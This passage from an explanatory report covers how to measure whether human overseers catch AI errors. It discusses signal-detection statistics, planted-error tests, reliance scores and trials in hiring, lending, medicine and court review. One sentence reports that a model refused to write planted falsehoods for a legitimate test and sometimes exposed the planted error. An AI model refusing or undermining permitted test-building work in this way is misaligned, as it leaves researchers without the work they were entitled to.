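| | Overseer objects | Overseer accepts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output is wrong | 88 | 112 | 200 |
| Output is correct | 980 | 8,820 | 9,800 |

The overseers miss more than half of the errors, and only 88 of their 1,068 objections, about 8 percent, concern a real one. They object to just 10 percent of correct outputs, but correct outputs are so much more common than errors that false alarms far outnumber the errors caught. Somebody has to look into each objection, and colleagues who find that eleven out of twelve are unfounded may stop taking them seriously.

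An employer could tell the overseers to be more critical. If that moved c to 0 and left d′ at 1.13, they would catch 143 errors but challenge about 2,800 correct outputs. Or the provider could show them better information about each case. If that raised d′ to 2 and the false-alarm rate stayed at 10 percent, they would catch about 153 errors and challenge only 980 correct outputs. Someone who looked only at the number of errors caught would rate these two changes almost the same.

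### How many planted errors a test needs

Suppose a provider wants to show that recruiters miss fewer than 5 percent of errors. If a recruiter's true miss rate were 5 percent, the chance of catching n independent errors in a row would be 0.95ⁿ. This chance first drops below 5 percent at n = 59. So a recruiter who catches 59 out of 59 planted errors has shown, with 95 percent confidence, a miss rate below 5 percent. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, uses the general formula to work out how many AI drafts somebody has to check, without finding a fault, before it is safe to stop checking:

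$$n \geq \frac{\ln 20}{-\ln(1-q)} \approx \frac{3}{q}$$

Here q is the highest acceptable rate. For a miss rate below 1 percent, the test needs 299 planted errors.

Good overseers will often fail this test. A recruiter who misses only 2 percent of errors on average has a 30 percent chance of catching all 59. The provider can allow one miss by planting 93 errors, or two by planting 124, as long as it chooses the number before the test starts. Smaller tests are much less conclusive than they seem. A recruiter who flags 16 of 20 planted errors has a hit rate of 80 percent in that test, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 56 to 94 percent.

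Having many people judge the same few errors doesn't make up for the small number of errors. The EduPanel experts made 312 judgements about planted errors, but there were only 26 errors, so the results are better evidence about those 26 than about errors in general. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, who are developing a commercial test of how well people work with AI, cite a long-standing finding from educational testing in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) that a person's score depends heavily on which tasks they happen to get. A test therefore needs a variety of errors as well as a large number. It also needs enough correct outputs to estimate the false-alarm rate precisely, because that rate matters a great deal when most outputs are correct.

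Small tests also cause a technical problem. If a recruiter catches every error, the hit rate is 1 and z is infinite. Peh and colleagues therefore add 0.5 to the number of hits and 1 to the total number of errors, and correct false alarms in the same way. Catching five out of five errors then gives a z of 1.38, while catching 59 out of 59 gives 2.39. A perfect score on the smaller test can therefore produce a much lower d′, which is appropriate because five errors are much weaker evidence.

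### Appropriate reliance

Researchers who study how people use AI advice often measure appropriate reliance, which means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments that measure it. Ten of them use what the review calls the traditional view, counting how often people accept wrong advice (over-reliance) and reject right advice (under-reliance). When the decision is yes or no, these measures are the same as the miss rate and the false-alarm rate.

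Another ten experiments also look at what people thought before they saw the advice. Participants decide alone, see the AI's advice, and then make a final decision. The interesting cases are those where the person and the AI disagree at first and one of them is right. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sets out the four possible outcomes:

| First decision | AI advice | Final decision | Outcome |
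|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Correct AI reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Incorrect self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance |

Researchers combine the person's first decision, the AI's advice and the person's final decision into two scores. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives the formulas. Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which the person switched to the right answer, out of those where their first decision was wrong and the AI's advice was right. Relative self-reliance is the share in which the person kept the right answer, out of those where their first decision was right and the AI's advice was wrong.

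Two hypothetical recruiters each assess 100 applications and disagree with the AI about 40 of them. The AI is right in 30 of the 40 and wrong in ten. The first recruiter switches to the AI's view in 18 of the 30, a relative AI reliance of 60 percent, and in three of the ten. Keeping their own view in the other seven gives them a relative self-reliance of 70 percent. The second switches in 13 of the 30 and eight of the ten, and scores 43 and 20 percent. Both switched 21 times. Eight of the reviewed experiments report how often people switch and eight report how often they agree with the AI, but neither figure would distinguish between these recruiters. Questionnaires about trust don't help much either. Raees and Papangelis note that people can express high trust in a system simply because it tends to agree with them.

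The two scores leave out every case in which the person and the AI agree from the start, including those where both are wrong. If a recruiter and the software both mark down foreign degrees, they never disagree about them, and the recruiter can still get a perfect score. The traditional view counts these cases as over-reliance, so it suits a test under Article 14 better. Asking for a first decision also changes the job, since many overseers see the AI's output before forming their own view. 20 of the 22 experiments used novices rather than people with relevant expertise, so their typical scores are a poor guide to what trained recruiters would do.

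### Weighting errors by harm

A plain hit rate gives every error the same weight. Suppose a test contains 16 wrong dates of employment and four unjustified rejections, and a recruiter catches all of the dates and none of the rejections. The hit rate is 16 out of 20, or 80 percent. If an unjustified rejection does ten times as much harm as a wrong date, the recruiter prevented 16 out of 56 units of harm, or 29 percent. A provider that weights errors by harm should choose the weights before the test and also publish the results for each type of error.

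False alarms do harm too, for instance when a recruiter overturns a well-deserved invitation. Peh and colleagues give the standard formula for the best point at which to object:

$$\beta^{*} = \frac{P(\text{correct})}{P(\text{wrong})} \times \frac{\text{benefit of accepting a correct output instead of challenging it}}{\text{benefit of catching an error instead of missing it}}$$

An overseer should object when the evidence is at least β* times as likely to come from a wrong output as from a correct one. With 2 percent of outputs wrong, the first fraction is 98/2, or 49. If the two bell curves have equal width, the overseer's actual threshold is $e^{d'c}$, which is about 2.25 for the EduPanel experts. This threshold would be best if catching an error were worth about 22 times as much as leaving a correct output alone, because 49/22 is roughly 2.25. If errors were more serious than that, the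 experts should object more often.

There is no official figure for the cost of an unjustified rejection. Lijo, who writes about the time that AI saves, handles a similar problem by reporting the price at which the decision changes and letting readers judge whether the real price is higher or lower. In the worked example, the overseers catch 88 errors and challenge 980 correct outputs. If we ignore their wages and assume that every error they catch is corrected, this oversight is better than none when catching one error does more good than about 11 unnecessary challenges do harm.

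Some harms shouldn't be part of such a trade-off. Peh and colleagues cap the result when there is a serious failure, such as leaking private data, so that good work elsewhere can't make up for it. They mention data from one medical school where many candidates with high overall marks had missed steps essential to patient safety. A test for recruiters could likewise fail anyone who approves an openly discriminatory ranking, no matter how many wrong dates they catch.

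### Planted errors and natural errors

Planted errors may be easier to spot than the ones a system makes on its own. Researchers need indisputable errors, so they tend to discard subtle ones, as Dong and colleagues did with eight of theirs. They also excluded from their analysis six outputs where the AI's own score was more than a point off, so the study doesn't show how well the experts would catch the system's own mistakes.

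The only direct comparison of planted and natural errors here involves software instead of people, but the gap is large. *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026) tested automated checks on an AI system that answers questions from databases. The checks withheld between 70 and 100 percent of the planted errors, depending on the type, but only 43.7 percent of the wrong answers the system produced on its own. They also withheld 35.7 percent of the correct answers. This gives a d′ of about 0.2 for natural errors, compared with nearly 1 for the type of planted error the checks caught least often. People may not show the same gap, but a provider can't find out by testing only with planted errors.

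Researchers can make planted errors more realistic by copying the kinds that the system is known to make. Peh and colleagues use two that are common in machine-written summaries: claims with no basis in the source and omissions of relevant information. Their software inserts the errors after the AI has finished its draft, because the model refused when asked to state a falsehood, and sometimes revealed the planted error by explaining why. They also include true but surprising statements, to identify people who object to anything odd. Omissions deserve particular attention because all the AI reviewers struggled with them in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), which planted 100 errors in ten research papers. That benchmark used equal numbers of each type of error, but according to its limitations section, the types that reviewers are bad at catching could be the most common or most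 important ones in real papers.

A provider can also reuse mistakes that the system made in the past. These are realistic, but somebody eventually noticed them, so the test still leaves out the ones that are hardest to notice.

### Rare errors

People miss more errors when errors are rare. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, Wolfe and colleagues found that people searching images missed 7 percent of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30 percent when only one in a hundred did. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes the effect as stubborn and cites studies that found it even in trained radiologists and airport security staff. In cancer screening and baggage checks, well under 1 percent of cases contain a target, according to *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues,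 2026).

Much of the effect seems to come from response bias, since people who rarely see a target become less willing to report one. This is sensible up to a point, because under the formula for β*, an overseer should demand more evidence when errors are rarer. It becomes dangerous when a miss does far more harm than a false alarm. Most of this research concerns visual search, which is a different task from reading job applications, but both involve looking for something that is hardly ever there.

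About a quarter of the outputs in the EduPanel analysis were wrong, compared with 2 percent in the worked example. Real overseers who saw so few errors would probably object less often, so the estimates of 88 errors caught and 980 false alarms are both likely to be too high. If the overseers' criterion (c) rose from 0.72 to 1.2 and their sensitivity (d′) stayed the same, they would catch about 53 errors and challenge about 380 correct outputs.

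Adding reviewers doesn't necessarily help. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analysed an experiment in which students sorted images of blood cells into cancerous and healthy. When 10 percent of the cells were cancerous, the students missed 51.1 percent of them on average, and majority votes by groups of seven missed even more. If each person is more likely to miss an error than to catch it, a majority will usually miss it too. At the EduPanel hit rate of 44 percent, three independent reviewers deciding by majority would catch 41 percent of errors.

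Under the AI Act's rule for remote biometric identification, two people must each confirm a match, so either of them can block it. At the EduPanel rates, two independent reviewers would stop 69 percent of the wrong matches but also block 19 percent of the correct ones. Real reviewers would probably do less well, because both become less alert at the same time when errors are rare.

Making errors as rare in the test as they are in real use would fix this, but the test would take much longer. If 2 percent of outputs are wrong, a test with 59 planted errors needs 2,950 outputs. At forty seconds each, one recruiter would need almost 33 hours to review them. Ten recruiters could share the work, but the result would then describe the group rather than any one recruiter. A provider that can't run such a long test can run a shorter one with a higher share of errors and treat the hit rate as an upper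 limit. Employers can also plant test cases in daily work, where errors are already rare.

### Outputs with no agreed right answer

Signal detection analysis requires deciding which outputs are wrong. In the EduPanel study, one researcher made the final decision after reading the experts' ratings and the AI's comments. The experts agreed only moderately, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.38 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Dong and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with four other ways of setting the right answer, and the area under the curve stayed between 0.77 and 0.78. This is reassuring for planted errors of two points or more, which are wrong on almost any reading, but less so for the false-alarm rate, since some objections to "correct" scores may have been reasonable.

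A majority of experts can also be wrong. One video on cell division placed the copying of DNA in the wrong phase. The AI flagged the error, but all 12 experts had accepted the explanation as essentially correct. If the researchers had taken the experts' consensus as the truth, they would have marked an overseer wrong for agreeing with the AI.

Langer and colleagues accept that researchers have to choose a standard of fairness before they can count hits and false alarms for unfair outputs. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) raises the question of who gets to choose it. A provider of hiring software might tell employers the minimum share of minority applicants the system should select, and treat any lower share as an error. It is unclear whether the employer's recruiter has to accept that definition.

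Overseers in such cases may need a third option besides accepting and objecting, which is to refer the question to whoever is entitled to decide it. Peh and colleagues count it as a false alarm when a candidate blocks something that breaks no written rule, and expect the candidate to refer the question instead. A researcher could give recruiters the same option and report the number of referrals separately, because a referral is neither a hit nor a false alarm. The researcher would also need to watch that number, since a recruiter who refers every difficult case has left the overseeing to someone else.

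## Controlled experiments with overseers

A hit rate shows what share of errors recruiters catch, but not what raises or lowers it. Suppose recruiters who volunteer to try a provider's new screen flag 60 percent of planted errors, while their colleagues on the old screen flag 44 percent. The new screen may be better, or the volunteers may be keener. If the provider instead assigns the screens at random, both groups will have roughly the same mix of keen and careless recruiters and will be similar in ways nobody thought to measure, so a gap too large to be chance comes from the screen.

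Statisticians have a rule of thumb for the size of such a trial. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference Δ between two rates at the usual 5 percent significance level, each group needs about

$$n \approx \frac{16\,p(1-p)}{\Delta^2}$$

judgements, where p is the average of the two rates. For 44 against 60 percent, that is 16 × 0.52 × 0.48 / 0.16², or 156 judgements about planted errors in each group. The formula assumes that the judgements are independent, but a careful recruiter who judges 20 errors will catch most of them and a careless one will miss most of them. If judgements by the same recruiter have a correlation of 0.1, each group needs 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9 times as many, which means about 450 judgements from 23 recruiters.

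### Five designs

| What differs between the groups | What researchers learn | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| AI advice or no advice | Whether the AI makes people's decisions better or worse | Good advice can raise accuracy even if nobody catches the AI's errors |
| A fair AI or a biased one | How much of the bias reaches the final decision | Real bias may be subtler |
| One interface or another, with the same outputs | Which interface helps overseers more | The result holds only for errors like those in the test |
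| An AI whose reliability falls in steps, or the same AI with a different way of working | Whether overseers notice that a system has got worse | People also get tired, or better at the task, as the test goes on |
| The label "AI" or "human" on identical advice | Whether people judge machines and colleagues by different standards | It gives no information about the quality of the advice |

Comparing a fair AI with a biased one is a particularly good way to test oversight under Article 14, because effective overseers should make nearly the same final decisions with both. Suppose that, without human review, biased hiring software invites applicants with foreign degrees 20 percentage points less often than fair software does. If the difference falls to 12 points when recruiters review the recommendations, the recruiters have removed 40 percent of the bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language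 Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* uses the same method for errors in general, comparing physicians who received erroneous recommendations with physicians who received error-free ones.

Researchers can also vary the quality of the advice within one person's caseload. In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) gave physicians chest X-rays with diagnostic advice that was sometimes inaccurate. They asked the physicians to rate the advice and make a diagnosis, which separates noticing an error from correcting for it in the diagnosis.

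### Hiring and lending with a discriminatory AI

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, compared a fair AI with a discriminatory one in hiring and lending. For *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany and had them choose between real applicants.

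The applicants were 528 members of the public. In one task, they had five minutes to add up as many rows of four small numbers as they could, and managed 61 on average. In another, they decided how much of a loan to repay, from 0 to 300 points, and repaid 108 on average. The researchers used the results to train AI systems that predicted who would do well, based on age, education, income and a questionnaire score that stood in for a job interview. The discriminatory AI also used gender and nationality, and it favoured men strongly and Germans slightly. The researchers left both characteristics out of the fair AI after a standard technique for reducing bias failed to protect both at once. Leaving them out lowered the accuracy of the hiring model from 91 to 85 percent.

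Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants and picked one from each pair. Of the professionals, 460 had no AI, 474 had the fair AI and 477 had the discriminatory one. Both AIs graded each applicant overall and on each characteristic, using a five-step scale from two minuses to two pluses. The researchers told participants whether their AI took gender and nationality into account, warned users of the discriminatory AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, and explained that they could ignore the grades. Participants earned more money if the applicants they chose did well.

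They followed both AIs equally often, which was hardly at all. Even when the AI graded one applicant two levels above the other, the largest difference in the experiment, they chose the higher-graded applicant only about 55 percent of the time. Tossing a coin would have given 50 percent. They would have done better by following the AI:

| | Hiring: average sums solved | Lending: average points repaid |
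|---|---|---|
| Chosen without AI | 59.1 | 109.1 |
| Chosen with the fair AI | 59.9 | 107.2 |
| Recommended by the fair AI | 61.2 | 114.9 |
| Chosen with the discriminatory AI | 59.9 | 109.8 |
| Recommended by the discriminatory AI | 64.8 | 119.8 |

Without AI, the professionals were already biased. They chose a woman over an otherwise similar man in about 54 percent of comparisons, and were 3.5 percentage points less likely to choose someone from the other country than from their own. With the fair AI, the preference for women disappeared, but German participants remained biased against Italians. With the discriminatory AI, male participants switched to favouring men, and participants as a whole chose Italians less often. Some of the AI's bias therefore affected participants' choices, even though they mostly disregarded its advice.

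The discriminatory AI pushed people towards choosing men, which partly offset their existing preference for women. An auditor who looked only at the overall gender gap could wrongly conclude that this AI had made hiring fairer.

EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), a news article from the Joint Research Centre's policy team, concludes that human oversight alone is insufficient to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it. An earlier EU Policy Lab article (2024) reports that overseers "largely ignored AI advice", and the team's conference paper, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, attributes the results to algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is better than one's own judgement. A warning about automation bias (relying too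 much on a machine), as in Article 14(4)(b), would therefore do little for people who already disregard the AI.

Questionnaires would not have revealed most of this. Participants rated the fair and the discriminatory AI as equally fair, even though the researchers had told them which one they were using. Those who said they had relied on the AI were no more likely to have followed it.

The experiment is good evidence that discrimination can persist when a professional makes the final decision. It is weaker evidence about oversight in the sense of Article 14, because nobody asked the participants to look for discrimination, and they earned money for picking good performers. Many may have lacked what Sterz and colleagues call fitting intentions. People whose job is to find bias, and who can see statistics on hundreds of decisions instead of 12 pairs, might do much better.

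Gaudeul and colleagues then interviewed 13 of the professionals. Many put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. One banker said, "A bank is there to make money, not to help people." The professionals also asked for clearer guidance on when to override an AI, and for feedback on whether their decisions had turned out well. In follow-up workshops, seven of them said the experiment resembled their work. But they questioned the choice of characteristics, such as income in hiring, and some wanted finer grades, such as a score from 0 to 100.

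Fourteen experts discussed the results at a separate workshop. Some doubted that leaving out gender and nationality makes an AI fair, since other characteristics can stand in for them. The researchers concluded that organisations should monitor both the AI's recommendations and the final decisions for bias, and review overrides. The interviews suggest why professionals might go along with a discriminatory recommendation that suits their employer, but 13 volunteers can't show how common this attitude is.

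### An AI that gets steadily worse

An overseer may also have to notice when a system that used to work well stops working. *A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) describes a randomised trial of this ability, published in *npj Digital Medicine* in November 2026. The researchers gave 48 physicians an AI that helped them classify heart sounds, then lowered its reliability from 90 percent to 60, 50 and finally 0. The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81 percent to about 58 percent. Only six of them (12.5 percent) volunteered that the AI had got worse, and 37.5 percent said so when the researchers asked directly.

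The physicians' accuracy of 58 percent is poor, but because the AI was always wrong, they must have rejected at least 58 percent of its answers. That is more than the 44 percent of planted errors that the EduPanel experts caught. Many of the physicians evidently disagreed with the AI in individual cases without concluding that the system had failed. Article 14(4) covers both the ability to reject individual outputs and the ability to recognize that the system is failing, and a test that only counts corrected outputs would not measure the second.

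The last block is hard to interpret because every AI answer in it was wrong, so researchers can't calculate a false-alarm rate or d′. The researchers also deliberately mismatched the sounds and the visual cues, which may have made the task harder, so some of the fall in accuracy could be unrelated to trust in the AI. In such trials, a comparison group whose AI stays at 90 percent accuracy can show how much of a decline comes from tiredness.

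The trial also tested cognitive forcing, a popular remedy for automation bias that makes people form their own view before they see the AI's answer. It did not improve performance. In the last block, physicians who judged first were right 52 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent for those who saw the AI's answer first. The trial had only 48 physicians, so this is better evidence that cognitive forcing failed to help than that it does harm.

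Other research suggests that the order does matter. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, describes a study in which laypeople and physicians deferred more to an AI when they saw its recommendation before making their own judgement. The findings are compatible, because judging first may make people less deferential, but that only helps if their own judgement is good. In the heart-sound trial, the conflicting cues may have led physicians to a wrong first answer. If so, cognitive forcing should work best for errors that the overseer would not have made alone. A provider that wants to rely on it should first measure how well its users do without the AI.

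### Changing only the label

Overseers may also apply a different standard to a machine than to a colleague. Sofoklis Goulas, Rigissa Megalokonomou and Panagiotis Sotirakopoulos tested this in a preregistered experiment, published in *PNAS Nexus* and described by Parker (2026) in *Humans Monitoring AI*. Education experts graded student work with the help of recommended grades. Both groups received identical recommendations, but the researchers told one group that they came from an AI and the other that they came from a human grader.

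When a recommended grade was harsher than the expert would have given, experts raised it more if they thought it came from an AI. According to Parker, the gap in how they corrected grades was 22 percent larger under the AI label. This is a relative figure, so a gap of 5 points would grow to 6.1. Since only the label differed, the quality of the recommendations cannot explain the effect. Parker interprets this to mean that experts respect a colleague's severity but feel entitled to correct an AI's.

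People's readiness to correct an AI's harsh grades could make oversight better or worse. Their corrections are useful if the AI grades too harshly. But if the harsh grade is right, they introduce an error, and a student graded by an AI gets a better mark than one whose teacher graded just as harshly. Researchers would need to compare the corrected grades with an independent standard to find out which is happening.

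The label doesn't always matter. In a randomised study reported in *Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds* (2026), internal medicine faculty rated consultation advice equally highly, and adopted it at nearly identical rates, whether they believed it came from an AI or a human specialist. Grading leaves more room for leniency than much medical advice does, which might explain the difference, but the two studies also differ in profession, task and type of advice. Providers should use the real label when testing overseers, because recruiters who correct rankings they believe a colleague produced may treat the same rankings differently when they know software made them.

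### When review worked

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), the best-known summary of earlier research on people working with AI, pooled the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. Combinations tended to do better than either alone when the person was better than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. The Joint Research Centre's results fit this pattern, since its participants chose worse applicants than the AI recommended.

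A 2026 experiment on court work had better results. When someone in the United States is sued over a debt and does not respond, the court can issue a default judgment, letting the creditor win without a contest. Someone at the court is supposed to check the creditor's paperwork first. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) audited 188 cases in which the Superior Court of Los Angeles had granted such judgments. They found that 4 percent had defects that should have prevented the judgment, 10 percent had inconsistencies that should have reduced the amount, and 32 percent had errors the creditor should have corrected first.

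They then built an assistant that checks seven legal requirements, such as whether the creditor sued within four years of the last payment. For each one, it gives a recommendation and an explanation, and cites the relevant quotes or tables in the original documents. Sixty-six law students received 80 minutes of training and then reviewed case files averaging about 55 pages for up to ten minutes each, some with the assistant and some without. Students with the assistant judged the requirements 5.3 percentage points more accurately and were 26 percent faster.

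This improvement was more than a shift in how readily the students objected. Converting the published rates into d′ shows that they became better at telling defective cases from valid ones for all three types of defect:

| What the defect should lead to | Defective cases | Caught without AI | Caught with AI | Valid cases rejected without AI | Valid cases rejected with AI | d′ without AI | d′ with AI |
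|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejection | 11 | 73% | 82% | 18% | 9% | 1.5 | 2.3 |
| A smaller amount | 18 | 61% | 94% | 7% | 9% | 1.8 | 2.9 |
| A corrected filing | 44 | 86% | 89% | 31% | 18% | 1.6 | 2.1 |

Some of these differences are based on very few cases. For the defects that should lead to rejection, the increase from 73 to 82 percent reflects one additional case, nine instead of eight. The evidence for the drop in wrongly rejected cases is better, because there were many more valid cases than defective ones.

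The errors in this table are mistakes in the creditors' paperwork, not mistakes by the AI. To study how well the students oversaw the assistant, Worledge and colleagues looked separately at its wrong recommendations. The students caught most of them but accepted some in cases that unassisted students had judged correctly. The assistant therefore caused some new errors, although it prevented more than it caused. Comparing only overall accuracy would not reveal the new errors, which are the ones human oversight is meant to stop.

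The results partly depart from the pattern that Vaccaro and colleagues found, in which people usually lower the accuracy of an AI that outperforms them. The assistant alone was more accurate than unassisted students on all seven requirements, yet students with the assistant were one to three percentage points more accurate than the assistant alone on six of them. This advantage was not statistically significant. On the seventh requirement, students with the assistant scored 91 percent and the assistant alone scored 93.

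### Why some reviews work and others fail

The most plausible explanation is that the law students could check the AI's answers. If the assistant gave 4 December 2022 as the date of the last payment, a student could open the cited page and check the date. The recruiters in the Joint Research Centre's experiment could not do this, because nothing on their screens could establish whether a stranger would be good at adding numbers. The education experts could see the student's work, but there was often no single correct grade. The physicians could listen to the heart sounds, but in the last block the sounds conflicted with what they saw.

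Worledge and colleagues suggest that AI assistance helps most when checking an answer is quicker than finding one. Their timing data support this. The assistant saved the students about 30 percent or more of their time on the four requirements that involve searching several pages for a specific fact. It saved only 7 percent on a requirement where they already knew where to look, and 18 percent on one that takes a lot of reasoning.

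People's roles may also matter. The law students had a checklist and instructions to verify each requirement, while the recruiters were trying to pick the best performer. The students and the assistant also made different mistakes, so each could correct the other's.

These explanations come from comparing experiments that differ in many ways, and participants weren't randomly assigned between them. The law students also had a different kind of task, more training and a more accurate AI. To test the explanation directly, researchers could give recruiters the same rankings, with the same planted errors, and show a random half of them the passage of the application behind each score. If being able to check explains the difference, that half should catch more errors without raising more false alarms.

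Hiring decisions involve both facts and predictions. A recruiter can check whether the software misread a foreign degree or a date of employment, but when the decision is made, nobody can check whether an applicant will be doing well in two years. Evidence that recruiters can correct the software's factual errors therefore doesn't show that they can correct its predictions.

### What explanations do for overseers

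Developers often add explanations to help people decide when to trust an AI, but the evidence that they help is mixed. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, the interface showed how each characteristic affected an applicant's grade. A participant could see a minus sign next to "female" and still not correct for it. Since both AIs came with these explanations, the experiment can't show whether participants would have done worse without them.

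The explanations also misled some participants about how the system worked. They came from LIME, a technique that approximates a complicated model by giving each characteristic a simple weight. In the interviews, professionals said that the AI assessed each characteristic in isolation, whereas they could see how age, income and education fitted together. Gaudeul and colleagues point out that the real model did combine the characteristics, and that the simplified explanations had encouraged the misunderstanding. An explanation that is easy to follow can therefore leave an overseer with a less accurate understanding of the system.

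In a study in the medical journal *JAMA*, clinicians became less accurate when they saw predictions from a systematically biased AI, and adding explanations did not significantly reduce the loss of accuracy, according to MDedge's *Systemic Bias in AI Models May Undermine Diagnostic Accuracy*. In the study that Columbia DBMI describes, physicians deferred to the AI especially strongly when they saw its explanation before making their own judgement.

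Worledge and colleagues, however, cite experiments in which explanations reduced over-reliance by helping people check the answer against evidence. They also describe an experiment by Nielsen and colleagues in which 206 law students worked with legal complaints. When AI highlighted relevant passages, the students needed 30 percent less time, without a measurable loss of quality. AI-written summaries improved neither speed nor quality.

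Explanations seem to help when they give the overseer something to check. A stated reason such as "The applicant scored low on experience" sounds equally convincing whether or not it is true. If the explanation is "The applicant lists no employment after 2019", with a link to the page, a recruiter can refute it in seconds by finding a job from 2021. The default-judgment study can't confirm this by itself, because the students got either the whole assistant or nothing, so it doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the citations. A trial of explanations needs at least three groups: one with only the recommendation, one with a stated reason, and one with the evidence. Some of the planted errors should come with real quotes that don't support the conclusion, because users may trust a citation without reading it.

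### From the laboratory to the job

A provider that tests its product on recruiters in a laboratory still has to judge how well they would oversee it at work. Several differences between the two settings make oversight look better in the laboratory than it is in practice, and a few make it look worse.

Experiments rarely reproduce the consequences that overriding an AI has for the person who does it. In the Joint Research Centre's study, hiring professionals who chose for themselves instead of following the discriminatory AI gave up an average of 4.9 correct sums, worth about 84 cents. At work, a wrong override can damage a career. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports research suggesting that doctors who disagree with an AI run a greater risk of losing a malpractice suit. A physician who rejects bad advice in an experiment may therefore accept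 it in a hospital. But higher stakes can also make people more careful. Several professionals told Gaudeul and colleagues that they would trust an AI less for an important decision, such as financing a house instead of a car, although interview answers are weak evidence of what people would do.

**Time pressure.** AHRQ, the US government's agency for research on healthcare quality, warns that automation bias is a particular risk when people are short of time or have a heavy workload. The law students had up to ten minutes per case, while the court's own attorneys have about four. The effect of a shorter limit is hard to predict. Attorneys might accept more of the assistant's mistakes because they have no time to open the citations, but they would also miss more defects when working without the assistant. A provider can measure the effect by randomly assigning time limits, including the one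 its customers use.

**Training and experience.** About 38 percent of the physicians in the heart-sound trial were still in training, and the law students were new to debt cases, whereas court staff often have months of practice and feedback from judges. Real overseers might do better in both settings. The hiring and banking professionals were experienced, but their experience was of little use for predicting who can add quickly. Recruiting professionals makes a sample realistic only if the task draws on what they know.

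**Who takes part.** Researchers often exclude people who would make poor overseers. In the Joint Research Centre's study, the researchers screened out about a third of the professionals who started the survey because they failed questions that checked whether they understood the experiment. The researchers also removed anyone who finished in under five minutes. Such rules improve the data, but a real employer's results include the decisions of its hastiest recruiters. A provider should therefore report how many people it excluded, and repeat the analysis with as many of them as possible included.

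**Error frequency.** The heart-sound AI went from 10 percent wrong to completely wrong in a few steps, which is far more abrupt than most failures in practice. A sudden collapse should be easier to notice than a slow decline, so it is worrying that most physicians didn't report this one. But the trial may overestimate how well physicians would catch individual errors in practice, because people are more likely to miss an error when errors are rare. The default-judgment assistant was closer to normal use, with 2 to 13 percent of its recommendations wrong, depending on the requirement.

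**Being observed.** People who know they are in a study usually take more care and may do what they think the researchers want. The law students worked through their cases in a supervised session with a countdown timer on the screen. A recruiter doing routine work has no such reminder that someone will examine each decision. Researchers can reduce this effect by not telling participants which outputs contain planted errors, but they can't remove it while participants know they are being tested.

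Participants in an experiment use a system because the researchers put it in front of them, but people at work may not use it. Medcalf's *AI-enabled stethoscopes show promise for improving diagnosis of cardiovascular conditions* describes a large trial in the British National Health Service of a stethoscope that uses AI to detect heart disease. Introducing it didn't significantly increase the number of heart failure diagnoses, mainly because many doctors didn't use it consistently. When doctors used it as intended, diagnoses were substantially faster and more frequent. This second comparison is less reliable because doctors chose how often to use the device, and those who used it most may already have been more attentive to heart disease. Tests of oversight tools have the same problem. If a provider randomly gives half of its customers' recruiters a new warning screen, it should compare everyone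 who received the screen, including those who switched it off, with everyone who didn't.

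## Measuring oversight in systems already in use

After a year of using software to rank job applicants, an employer has thousands of real decisions to study that its recruiters made under their usual workload. Its records probably include the software's recommendations, the recruiters' decisions, who made them and how long each one took. They rarely show which decision was correct, so a researcher has to find another way to tell good oversight from bad.

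### Override logs

Suppose that two employers each log 10,000 recommendations, and that the recruiters at both override 100 of them, or 1 percent.

| | Employer A | Employer B |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides | 100 | 100 |
| Wrong recommendations | 100 | 1,000 |
| Wrong recommendations that recruiters overrode | 80 | 50 |
| Wrong recommendations that recruiters accepted | 20 | 950 |
| Hit rate | 80% | 5% |

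Employer A has an accurate system and alert recruiters. Employer B's system is wrong ten times as often, and its recruiters approve nearly everything. The two employers' logs look the same because they show only the first row of the table.

To tell the two apart, each employer could ask experienced recruiters to reassess a random sample of the accepted recommendations, without seeing what the software or the first recruiter decided. In a sample of 300, they would find about 29 errors at employer B and probably none or one at employer A.

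That would expose B's rubber-stamping, but it wouldn't show how many errors A's recruiters catch. Finding no errors in 300 applications is consistent with an error rate of up to 1 percent, or as many as 99 missed errors among the 9,900 accepted recommendations. In that case, A's recruiters would have caught only 80 of 179 errors, or 45 percent. The more accurate the system is, the more applications somebody has to review again to measure the hit rate, and at some point planting errors takes less work.

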